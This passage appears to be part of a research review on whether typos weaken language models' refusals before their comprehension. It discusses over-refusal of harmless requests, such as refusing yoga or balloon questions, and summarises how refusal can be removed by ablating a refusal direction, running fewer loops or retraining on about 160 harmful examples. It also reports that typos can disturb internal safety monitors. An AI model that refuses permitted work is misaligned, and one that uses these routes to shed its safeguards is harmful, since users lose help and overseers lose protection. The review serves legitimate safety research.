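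For each altered word, such as "desgin", they measured how similar the network's internal activity was to its activity for the correct word. If the network resembles a human reader, the alterations that produce the most similar activity should also help people most as hidden primes. Seven of the networks were convolutional, meaning they look for the same small visual features in every part of an image. These networks ranked roughly 75 to 86 per cent of the possible pairs of the 28 alterations in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other four were transformers, the type of network that language models use, but with patches of an image as input. They agreed with people on about 63 to 69 per cent of the pairs.

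The convolutional networks matched human results about as well as the psychologists' theories of letter position did, and sometimes better. They also learned which letters look alike, a factor most of those theories ignore. Their success depended on learning English words, since networks trained only on photographs did much worse. The overlap between the pictures of the text did not predict the human results.

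The convolutional networks still differed from people in some ways. Seeing only half of a word, such as "des" for "design", sped people up by 26 milliseconds, but the networks predicted a much smaller benefit. Bowers and others have also argued that networks can match human data for the wrong reasons, for example by recognising objects from texture where people use shape. The results for transformers do not show that language models read differently from people, because these transformers had to recognise letters from pixels and had no sentences to learn from.

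Even for people, the importance of the first letter depends on the task. A prime with its first two letters transposed ("edsign") sped up responses by 29 milliseconds, and one with two inner letters transposed ("desgin") sped them up by 31. In ordinary reading, however, transpositions at the beginning of a word do much more harm than transpositions inside it. A difference between people and models could therefore come from comparing different tasks. As usual, transposed letters helped more than wrong ones. The prime "dewvgn", with two wrong letters in the middle, sped up responses by only 15 milliseconds.

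### A fair comparison

A better experiment would give people and models the same sentences, the same misspellings and the same question. It could use the pairs that Sperduti and Moreo found, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", which have the same letters. An experimenter can vary how strongly the spelling favours one of them, since "sepctre" is one swap away from "spectre" and "secptre" is one swap away from "sceptre". The sentence could favour "sceptre" ("The king raised his ..."), "spectre" ("The children fled from the ...") or neither ("She drew the ...").

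People would say which of the two words the writer meant, and the experimenter would compare the probabilities a model gives to the same two answers. For both people and models, the experimenter would measure how much the sentence multiplies the odds of a word. If that factor stays the same as the letters become less informative, the reader combines letters and context by a fixed rule. If it grows, the reader gives context more weight. Wei and colleagues' claim would be right if the factor grew for people and stayed constant for models.

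Some sentences would need to have the helpful words before the misspelling and others after it, because a left-to-right model handles the two cases differently. People would read the sentences with and without a time limit, and models would answer both immediately and after writing out their reasoning. To compare two kinds of error, a second set of words would have letters either swapped or replaced with wrong ones in the same positions, at the beginning, middle and end of the word.

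The experimenter would also need correctly spelled words split into as many tokens as the misspelled ones, as in Tsuji and colleagues' control. The best comparison would include two models trained on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with single characters. If only the character model gave the same pattern of answers as people, the tokenizer would be the likely cause of the difference.

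## Does safety behaviour fail before comprehension does?

Researchers can measure a model's comprehension and safety behaviour on the same requests, first spelled correctly and then at several typo rates. Safety behaviour fails first if its score drops below its correctly spelled baseline at a lower typo rate than the comprehension score does.

Researchers who study ordinary misspelled text have so far made only parts of the comparison between safety behaviour and comprehension. Their results are also easy to misread, because which of the two appears to fail first can depend on how the researchers measure a drop in each.

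### Measuring the drop

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about the meaning of a set of harmful requests, and refuses 95 per cent of those requests. When one word in five has a typo, it answers 81 per cent correctly and refuses 76 per cent. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity every reply that is not a refusal counts as unsafe.

| Measure | Comprehension | Refusal |
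|---|---|---|
| Score with correct spelling | 90% | 95% |
| Score with typos | 81% | 76% |
| Points lost | 9 | 19 |
| Share of the original score lost | 10% | 20% |
| Failures | 10% → 19% | 5% → 24% |
| Growth in failures | 1.9 times | 4.8 times |

Refusal lost 19 points and comprehension lost 9, so refusal looks about twice as fragile by that measure. The contrast is larger when measured by growth in failures, since wrong answers not quite doubled while unsafe replies increased nearly fivefold. But growth in failures is a poor measure of fragility because it depends so much on the starting score. If refusals had dropped only from 99 to 95 per cent, unsafe replies would still have increased fivefold, although refusal would have lost 4 points, fewer than comprehension. A company that wants to know how much more harm its model could do needs the points lost, which amount to 19 more unsafe replies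 for every 100 harmful requests.

Correcting for guessing can even reverse the ranking. If each comprehension question had two options, the model could score 50 per cent by guessing. Its score above guessing would have dropped from 40 points to 31, a loss of 22.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for refusal. The same correction reversed the ranking of two tasks in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Experimenters should therefore choose the measure, and decide how large a drop counts as failure, before seeing the results.

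### Lost refusals and harmful replies

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a harmless reply, for example because it misread the request and answered a different one. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) counted such replies separately. It tested nine models with spoken requests, so its results concern speech and language, not spelling. The average refusal rate was 81.5 per cent for requests in a single language and 69.8 per cent for requests that mixed two languages other than English. Harmful replies rose only from 16.4 to 20.9 per cent, while off-topic replies rose from 2.0 to 9.3 per cent and accounted for most of the drop in refusals. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful reply would have overestimated the increase in harm by a factor of 2.6.

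Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding does not explain the harmful replies, because some of the models with the best comprehension were among the least safe. This comparison between models does not show that a model understood the particular requests it failed to refuse.

Counting harmful replies directly is difficult because judges disagree about which replies are harmful. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and used other language models to judge the replies. In a pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the share of replies rated harmful from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent, while the two judges agreed much more closely about which replies were refusals. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose refusal as their main measure and reported harmful replies separately. After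 the main experiment, people checked a sample of 185 replies. The main judge agreed with their final verdict on refusal for 182 of them and on harmfulness for 178.

### Replies that change by chance

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful requests with realistic typos or different wording. The changes made replies less stable, turning some safe replies unsafe and some unsafe replies into refusals.

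The number of replies that change is a poor measure of whether typos made a model less safe, because replies can change in either direction. If typos turn 10 refusals into unsafe replies and 8 unsafe replies into refusals, 18 replies have changed, but there are only 2 more unsafe replies. A result that combines typos with paraphrases also doesn't isolate the effect of misspelling, because paraphrasing changes more than the spelling.

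Some replies would change even if the experimenter sent the same text twice, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this with 876 harmful requests and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with varying amounts of randomness, and another model classed each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one verdict. When the software always picked the most likely token, 5 to 12 per cent of requests still received more than one verdict across five runs, possibly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

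Typical experiments compare only two runs, so they should show fewer chance changes than a comparison of 20 runs. Larsen found that a single run matched the overall verdict 92.4 per cent of the time, so two runs of the same text could disagree on up to about 15 per cent of requests even without typos. An experimenter can avoid blaming typos for these changes by running the correctly spelled request several times and counting only the additional changes that appear when it is misspelled.

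The choice of requests also affects how many replies change. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A set with many borderline requests will produce many changed replies even if the typos have no effect.

### Harmless requests as a control

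If a model refuses fewer harmful requests when they contain typos, it might be worse at recognising harm, or it might be refusing less of everything. To find out which, an experimenter can pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and wording, and add the same kind and number of typos to both.

Models also refuse some harmless requests that are spelled correctly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to safety training, in which models learn to associate refusal with innocent wording that also appears in harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes tests that use harmless requests resembling unsafe ones, which would be suitable for measuring such refusals.

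The next table shows three ways that typos could affect a model, again with invented numbers.

| Spelling | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 15% | |
| Typos | 76% | 15% | The model has become worse at recognising harm |
| Typos | 76% | 3% | The model refuses less of everything |
| Typos | 95% | 60% | The model refuses many requests that it can't read |

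An experimenter who tested only harmful requests could not tell the first two results with typos apart. The model fails to refuse 24 per cent of harmful requests in both, so they are equally dangerous, but they might need different fixes. In the last result, the same experimenter would see no change in safety behaviour, although the model has become much less useful.

The control needs enough requests to be informative. Zhou and colleagues used 190 harmful requests but only 50 harmless ones. They found no clear effect of translation on refusals of the harmless requests, but their estimates ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6. They could easily have missed an effect as large as the one they found for many of the harmful requests.

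### Counting only the requests a model understood

Leaving out every request that the model misunderstood can bias a test of whether refusals drop, because typos affect which requests remain.

Measuring refusal only on requests the model can still read can make refusal appear to rise or fall even when no reply changes. For example, a model might receive 50 blunt harmful requests and 50 borderline ones, and refuse all the blunt requests and 40 of the borderline ones, for an overall refusal rate of 90 per cent. Suppose typos then make 40 of the borderline requests unreadable, but the model replies to every request as before. If it refuses eight of the ten borderline requests it can still read, it refuses 58 of the 60 readable requests, or 97 per cent. If typos had instead made 40 of the blunt requests unreadable, the rate would have been 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent.

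Comparing each remaining request with its own correctly spelled version prevents this mistake but leaves another. At a high typo rate, the requests a model can still read are often those where the typos missed the most important words. Those words may also be what makes the model refuse, so leaving out the requests where they were damaged could hide a real loss of safety. The remaining group also shrinks as the typo rate rises, so different points on the curve are based on different sets of requests.

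Zhou and colleagues tried this restriction with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its refusal rate differed by 5.3 percentage points depending on which part of a request they translated, in both Spanish and Chinese. They separately asked the model what each prompt meant, and it recovered the full content of 70 per cent of them. When they kept only the requests it had understood in both versions, the difference shrank to 4.6 points for Spanish and grew to 6.0 for Chinese. They treated these figures as a check on the main result, not a replacement for it. The experiment concerns translation, but the same problem would arise with misspelled text.

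A safer approach is to report every request and classify it by whether the model understood it and whether it refused. The strongest evidence that safety behaviour fails first would be many requests that the model refuses when spelled correctly but understands and answers when they contain typos. The experimenter would also have to check why a model failed a comprehension test, since it might refuse to restate a harmful request that it understood.

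### Insults in Bangla

Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, measured comprehension and a kind of safety behaviour in the same replies. They told five models that someone had called a student a derogatory name, and asked what the name meant. They used 53 Bangla terms and their English equivalents, which gave 265 replies for each set of terms. People recorded whether each reply explained the term correctly and whether it repeated the term.

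In one version, the researchers wrote the Bangla question in Latin letters (romanization). In another, they kept the usual script but put stray spaces inside the derogatory term.

| Version | Explained the term correctly | Repeated the term |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla, usual script | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Bangla, romanized | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Bangla, stray spaces | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| English, usual spelling | 97.0% | 92.8% |
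| English, stray spaces | 87.5% | 45.3% |

Romanization lowered comprehension by 5.3 points, while the models repeated the terms slightly more often. The increase was seven replies out of 265 and could be due to chance. Habib and colleagues argue that safety behaviour depends on familiar spellings and scripts rather than meaning, but the models already repeated 93 per cent of the terms in the usual script, so romanization had very little restraint to remove. The researchers also ran the English questions twice. These were already in Latin letters, so they presumably stayed the same, yet one model repeated the English terms 89 per cent of the time in the first run and 94 per cent in the second. That change was bigger than the average increase in Bangla.

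Repeating a term is also a doubtful sign of unsafe behaviour, because a reply that quotes an insult may help someone who has been insulted and wants to know what the word means. Romanized Bangla is a change of script, not a misspelling, and one of the five models correctly explained 96 per cent of the terms in it, compared with 79 per cent in the usual script.

With stray spaces, the models repeated far fewer terms. Habib and colleagues call this apparent caution a mirage and report that the models were often confused and wrote nonsense, or failed to answer in a way that would have included the term. This could explain most of the Bangla result, in which 83 replies did not repeat the term and 63 did not explain it correctly.

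Confusion could explain most of the drop in Bangla, but not most of the larger drop in English. Of the English replies, 145 did not repeat the term, but only 33 failed to explain it correctly, so at least 112 gave the right meaning without repeating it. The models may have recognised the terms as offensive and avoided them, or they may have had no reason to copy an oddly spaced word.

### Typos in messages to a medical chatbot

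Safety behaviour also includes cautious advice, and people who are ill or worried may well make typos when they write about their health. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how typos affect medical advice, using 61 questions from simulated cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers added or replaced a letter at a random 3 per cent of positions in the text, which damages roughly one in seven five-letter words.

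The researchers gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Another model recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a lab test or something similar. The researchers also collected extra replies to the original messages to see how often the advice changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from their results. The table shows the remainder in percentage points.

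| Advice | Changed in either direction | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| See a clinician | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 (could be chance) |
| Have a test or other resource | 0.9 | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.1 (could be chance) |

The last column covers only messages for which clinicians supplied the right answer, so its figures can be higher than those in the previous column.

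These results are less alarming than some accounts of them. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models suggested managing at home 7 to 9 per cent more often for all nine kinds of altered message. For typos, though, the 7 per cent in the paper is the share of advice about managing at home that changed in either direction. Changes towards staying at home rose by only 1.0 point, so most of the additional changes must have been towards more care. Dramatic language, such as adding "Oh god" to a message, raised changes towards staying at home by 6.5 points.

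Still, the typos led the models to wrongly tell slightly more patients to manage at home, and to more often withdraw their advice to see a clinician. Gourabathina and colleagues found that altering the messages did not change overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Gourabathina told MIT News that wrongly advising against a visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

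This is some evidence that cautious advice can get worse while accuracy holds steady. But when the same researchers tested diagnosis on 1,333 written cases, many of them based on medical exam questions, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, several times the loss of caution in the other test. The typos may not have caused all of that loss, because replacing full stops with exclamation marks lowered accuracy nearly as much. The two tests also used different texts, so their results can't be plotted on the same pair of curves.

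Other tests suggest that models can understand health-related text that is much more heavily damaged. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested typo rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent of characters, as well as replacing words with others that sound alike and removing words. Across all these changes, three models did at least as well as on the original text in 151 of 270 comparisons, and typos did less harm than missing words. However, the tasks included judging the emotion in a tweet and matching a medical abstract to a type of disease. A model can do either from a few readable words, whereas deciding whether a patient needs to see a doctor may depend on a single symptom.

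It isn't clear that clinicians would be more consistent than models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the MIT study, told MIT News that follow-up work had found models fragile to changes that don't affect clinicians. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports a case in which summaries written by a language model changed people's treatment decisions but not models' decisions. Those summaries changed the format of the text, so the result doesn't show how clinicians respond to typos.

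### How general is the effect?

*Latent Undertow* (2026), which tested ordinary, unplanned errors, gives the clearest example of typos defeating a refusal. A language model judged that 94.6 per cent of the misspelled requests kept their original intent. In examples with a few errors, Llama 3.1 8B gave essentially the same replies as it did without them, to both harmless and harmful requests. With errors throughout the text, it gave an unsafe reply to a harmful request whose meaning was intact.

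That shows the effect can happen, but the evidence is one request to one small model. A different model judged that the intent survived, which does not prove that Llama understood the request. In the larger sample, replies to heavily misspelled requests matched the originals less often, but a different reply is not necessarily less safe.

Ordinary typos can make a model less safe without hiding what the user means, but there is no good evidence that safety behaviour usually fails first. Light typos mainly make replies less consistent, though they also make medical advice slightly less cautious. Heavy typos may harm safety behaviour more, but they also damage comprehension, especially in small models. Researchers have not measured safety behaviour and comprehension on the same large set of misspelled requests.

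The effect probably also varies a great deal between models, judging by the experiments on translation and speech. Whichever parts of the harmful requests Zhou and colleagues translated, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97 and 99.5 per cent of them, while Mistral Small 4 refused between 74 and 88 per cent. In the speech experiment, eight of the nine models refused less often when Ceccatelli and colleagues mixed two languages other than English than when they used a single language. The refusal rate of the ninth, SALMoNN, rose from 72 to 84 per cent. If models differ as much in their response to spelling, a result from Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4 is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

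## Why might safety behaviour be more fragile than comprehension?

There are at least five reasons why typos might weaken a model's safety behaviour while it still understands the text, though it is not clear how often this happens. More than one could be true, and each predicts something that the others do not.

### Less practice at refusing

Developers train models on far more ordinary text than safety examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose base version was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. One stage of turning it into a chat assistant used about 2.15 million example prompts, of which 110,295, or 5 per cent, came from safety datasets. If each safety example were 500 tokens long, together they would be about a hundred-thousandth as long as the base version's training text.

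A model may have read "problem" misspelled in many ways but have seen very few refusals of misspelled requests, so it may understand a misspelled harmful request and still fail to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of failure as mismatched generalization. A model's general abilities come from a huge range of text and extend well to unfamiliar input, but its safety training uses much less data and tends to fit the patterns of its own examples.

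The best evidence comes from languages with little training text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave Qwen2.5 14B the same harmful requests in several languages. The model failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of them in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 61.5 per cent in Yoruba, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. These figures count every reply that is not a refusal, so some of the Tajik replies may have been useless rather than harmful. The figures also don't measure how well the model understood the requests.

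Refusals carry over well to languages that are better covered in the original training text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English and between 2.3 and 3.8 per cent in French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German and Russian. This suggests that refusals should also survive a few typos in English, a much smaller change than translation into Russian. But the same model failed to refuse 29.2 per cent of the requests in Korean, so good coverage may not be enough.

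Safety training also seems to leave a lot to chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and tested them on prompts designed to get around it. The rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984 when the models came from the same original training run, but only 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. The safety examples were the same, so they did not fully determine how a model treats unusual requests. These prompts were deliberate attacks, but if the same is true of typos, researchers who test only one model could mistake an accident of its training for a general weakness.

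To test whether narrow safety training is the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model on equally misspelled text. The first copy's training data would have typos only in harmless requests, while the second's would have them in harmful requests too. Both copies would learn to read misspelled words, but only the second would be trained on examples of refusing misspelled requests. If the second keeps refusing harmful requests at higher typo rates than the first, and both understand the requests equally well, narrow training is at least part of the cause.

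Safety examples can also go into the original training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models that started learning from them at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier did no obvious harm to the models' other abilities. Testing these models on requests with typos would show whether longer safety training makes refusals more robust.

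### A few crucial words

A reader can usually follow a passage without recognising every word, but one word may decide whether a request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the examples "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?", which differ only in their last word.

Suppose a model misreads each word with the same probability, independently of the others. One task requires it to read any seven words out of ten correctly, and another requires it to read one particular word correctly.

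| Chance of misreading each word | Failures when any 7 of 10 words are enough | Failures when one particular word is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% |
| 40% | 62% | 40% |

At a misreading rate of 10 per cent, the task that depends on one word fails almost eight times as often as the other task. At 30 per cent and above, it fails less often. If this difference explains why refusals are fragile, light typos should harm safety behaviour more than comprehension, and heavy typos should harm comprehension more.

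In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim provide evidence that refusals can depend on a few words. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety examples with differently worded refusals. Some refusals began with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason, while others gave only the reason. The researchers then tested the models on harmless requests containing alarming words.

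| Refusals in training | Complied with harmless requests, two tests | Complied with harmful requests, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

The model trained on stock phrases even refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim conclude that training on these phrases leads a model to link refusal with the surface wording of a request. A typo can split a word that triggers refusal into harmless-looking pieces, which may weaken the refusal even if the model still understands the request.

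However, the word that makes a request harmful is often also needed to understand it. A model that misreads "counterfeit" in a question about counterfeit money will probably answer a different question, and its answer may be harmless. For refusal to fail first, the model has to recover the word well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse. Comprehension can also depend on a single word, as when a maths problem mentions the number of apples only once. Tasks that depend on one word might therefore be more fragile than tasks that don't, whether or not they involve safety.

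A fair test would ask comprehension questions that depend on the same word as the refusal. If the model gets those questions wrong as often as it fails to refuse, the gap between comprehension and safety behaviour comes from the lack of redundancy. The experimenter could also add the same random typos to requests that mention the harm once and requests that mention it in several places. The typos should prevent fewer refusals when the harm appears several times.

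### A signal that has to be strong enough

To choose an answer, a model only needs to score it higher than the alternatives. Suppose a model gives three options scores of 6, 3 and 2, and typos weaken every score by 40 per cent. The scores become 3.6, 1.8 and 1.2, and the model still chooses the first option. But suppose the model refuses a request only if its internal signal of harm is above 5. If a harmful request produces a signal of 6 when spelled correctly, the same 40 per cent reduction lowers it to 3.6, so the model refuses the correctly spelled version but answers the one with typos.

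*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a result consistent with this account. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model's hidden state at layer 20 had already crossed the boundary from harmless to harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

But a refusal also has to beat alternatives. It usually starts with a word such as "Sorry", which competes with every other possible first word of the reply. Wang and colleagues measure this competition with a refusal score:

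refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

If refusal tokens have a total probability of 60 per cent, the score is log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. At 50 per cent it is zero. In the earlier example, the fixed threshold of 5 represents the model's tendency to answer. If typos also weaken that tendency by 40 per cent, it falls to 3, and the harm signal of 3.6 still exceeds it. The explanation therefore holds only if typos weaken the harm signal more than they weaken the tendency to answer. That is plausible, because models answer most requests and may do so by default, but the experiments described here have not tested it with typos.

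If there is a threshold, the model should first stop refusing the requests that were just above it, whichever words the typos damage. An experimenter could rank requests by their refusal score when spelled correctly, then check whether the model stops refusing the lowest-scoring ones at lower typo rates. If refusal depends on a few crucial words instead, it should matter more which words have typos.

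### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might recognise that a misspelled request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. This is possible only if recognition and refusal are at least partly separate inside the model.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's hidden states that controls refusal. They averaged the hidden states for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

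refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction involves only the first number. To remove it from a hidden state of (5, 3), the experimenter sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 3). Adding the difference to (1, 3) gives (5, 3).

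Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the models' activations made them refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

One direction does not account for every refusal, though. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions that leave out essential information and tasks that a model cannot perform. The cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in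 the categories unrelated to safety. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information.

A refusal direction does not necessarily represent harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate harmfulness direction. According to the researchers' post of the same name, at the last token of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests clustered together, whether or not the model refused them. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the hidden states clustered by whether the model would refuse.

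To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers gave models harmless requests followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Normally the models answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A reader of the post objected that "No" is not a true refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by making the model output words typical of refusals. Even so, the two directions have different effects.

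*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them. Recurrent-depth models pass their hidden states through the same block of layers several times, and whoever runs the model can reduce the number of passes, or loops, to save money. The table shows results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally uses four loops. Harm detection is how well a simple classifier can tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's hidden states, relative to its performance at four loops.

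| Loops | Harm detection | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests answered with real help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 78% | 87% | 4% |
| 2 | 100% | 69% | 71% | 21% |
| 1 | 96% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

With two loops, the model kept 89 per cent of its maths score but gave real help with harmful requests more than five times as often. With one loop, a classifier could still detect harm almost perfectly, but the model refused less than a third of harmful requests. Adding a refusal direction to the one-loop model partly restored the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, so the missing loops had probably weakened that direction.

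Azizi and colleagues changed the amount of computation, not the spelling, but typos might have a similar effect. A model needs several layers to recover a misspelled word. If it recovers the word late, it has fewer layers left to turn recognition of harm into a refusal. In Azizi and colleagues' results, refusal fell much further than harm detection in all three models compared at one loop, but it clearly fell further than maths ability in only one.

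The main objection is that the classifier can find information in hidden states that the model never uses, or respond to the wording of the requests instead of their meaning. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a classifier to tell correct refusals from mistaken ones, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They suspected that it had picked up differences in wording, because the two groups of requests came from different datasets. Azizi and colleagues reduced this problem for part of their set by including harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. *Latent Undertow* found that typos can also disturb the internal monitors that developers use to detect danger, even when the typos hardly change the model's replies.

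An experimenter could test this explanation with typos by asking a model in one conversation whether a misspelled request is harmful, and making the request itself in another. If the model calls the request harmful but doesn't refuse it, the typos have disrupted refusal but not the recognition of harm. If the typos also make the model worse at recognising harm, the failure starts earlier, perhaps with a crucial word that the model misread.

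### Differences in measurement

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure the two abilities. A comprehension question usually has one right answer, while deciding whether a reply is a refusal takes judgement. Arditi and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method doesn't show whether the rest of the reply makes sense or contains anything harmful, so they used another model to judge harm separately.

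People do not always agree about refusals either. Two of the researchers who worked with Chang labelled 1,200 replies, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 85 per cent of replies and would agree on 57 per cent by chance, their kappa is 0.28 / 0.43, or 0.65. The three people who labelled replies for WildGuard, a widely used automatic judge, reached 0.72 on a similar measure.

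Mistakes in judging can make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, with or without typos. If the judge mislabels about 2 per cent of replies to correctly spelled requests, the measured refusal rate will be about 93 per cent. If typos make the replies stranger and the judge mislabels about 10 per cent of them, the measured rate will be 86 per cent. The refusal rate would appear to drop by 7 points even though the model refused just as often. A multiple-choice comprehension test scored by a computer would not have this problem.

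Azizi and colleagues had a related problem. Models running fewer loops sometimes produced repetitive nonsense that the judge counted as harmful help. They measured how far each model's refusal rate for harmful requests exceeded its rate for harmless ones. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran one loop instead of four, this difference shrank by 0.86 counting every reply and by 0.69 excluding the broken ones. Broken text therefore accounted for about a fifth of the apparent loss.

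The remaining loss shows that a gap can survive careful measurement. Azizi and colleagues also cut replies to the same length, forced models to stop reasoning and answer, and compared the probability of a fixed refusal with that of a fixed sentence that begins to comply. The last method needs no judge and no generated text. Applying all these methods to misspelled requests would show how much of any gap is real. If refusals appeared to fail first in the judge's ratings but not in the probabilities, the judge would be the likely cause of the discrepancy.

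### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

If models recognise harm but fail to act on it, developers could try to strengthen the link between the two. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, trained models to do this. Their method, whose name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, measures how closely the hidden states match the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction just after it. Both measures are cosine similarities. For a harmful request, the training penalty is:

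penalty = max(0, target − harmfulness) + max(0, target − refusal)

Suppose the target is 0.5 and a model scores 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.2 for refusal. The harmfulness part of the penalty is zero and the refusal part is 0.3, so training raises the refusal score. For a harmless request, the penalty applies to any positive score on either direction. HARC applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because Chua and colleagues found that a model's hidden states often register harm while it is writing a harmful answer, even if they did not when it read the request. The method also trains the model to write refusals and penalises changes to its replies to harmless requests.

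The penalty pushes both signals up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones. It doesn't directly make one signal depend on the other, and Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect.

The table shows how HARC compared with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks are deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, and the ability score is an average over tests such as maths and programming.

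| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused, two tests | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43% | 11% and 7% | 67 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | 16% | 24% and 28% | 65 |
| Preference training | 7% | 49% and 22% | 65 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12% | 11% and 5% | 67 |
| RepBend | 8% | 88% and 81% | 55 |
| HARC | 9% | 4% and 8% | 67 |

Preference training and RepBend, which changes the hidden states for harmful requests more broadly, stopped slightly more attacks than HARC but caused many more refusals of harmless requests. Circuit Breakers, which steers the hidden states for harmful requests away from their usual values, came close to HARC on Llama, but on Qwen2.5 7B attacks succeeded 51 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers and 13 per cent against HARC.

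Ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples as HARC, so the examples alone do not explain why HARC did better. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, HARC also penalised changes to harmless replies, and this penalty could partly explain its low rate of mistaken refusals.

HARC can only strengthen a signal of harm that already exists. It lowered the success rate only from 35 to 29 per cent for one kind of attack that left the model's hidden states looking much as they do for harmless requests. Retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to undo HARC.

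The published tests of HARC did not include ordinary typos. HARC should help with misspelled requests if models recognise that they are harmful but fail to refuse, and much less if the typos prevent models from recognising the harm. Testing HARC on such requests would therefore help show which happens.

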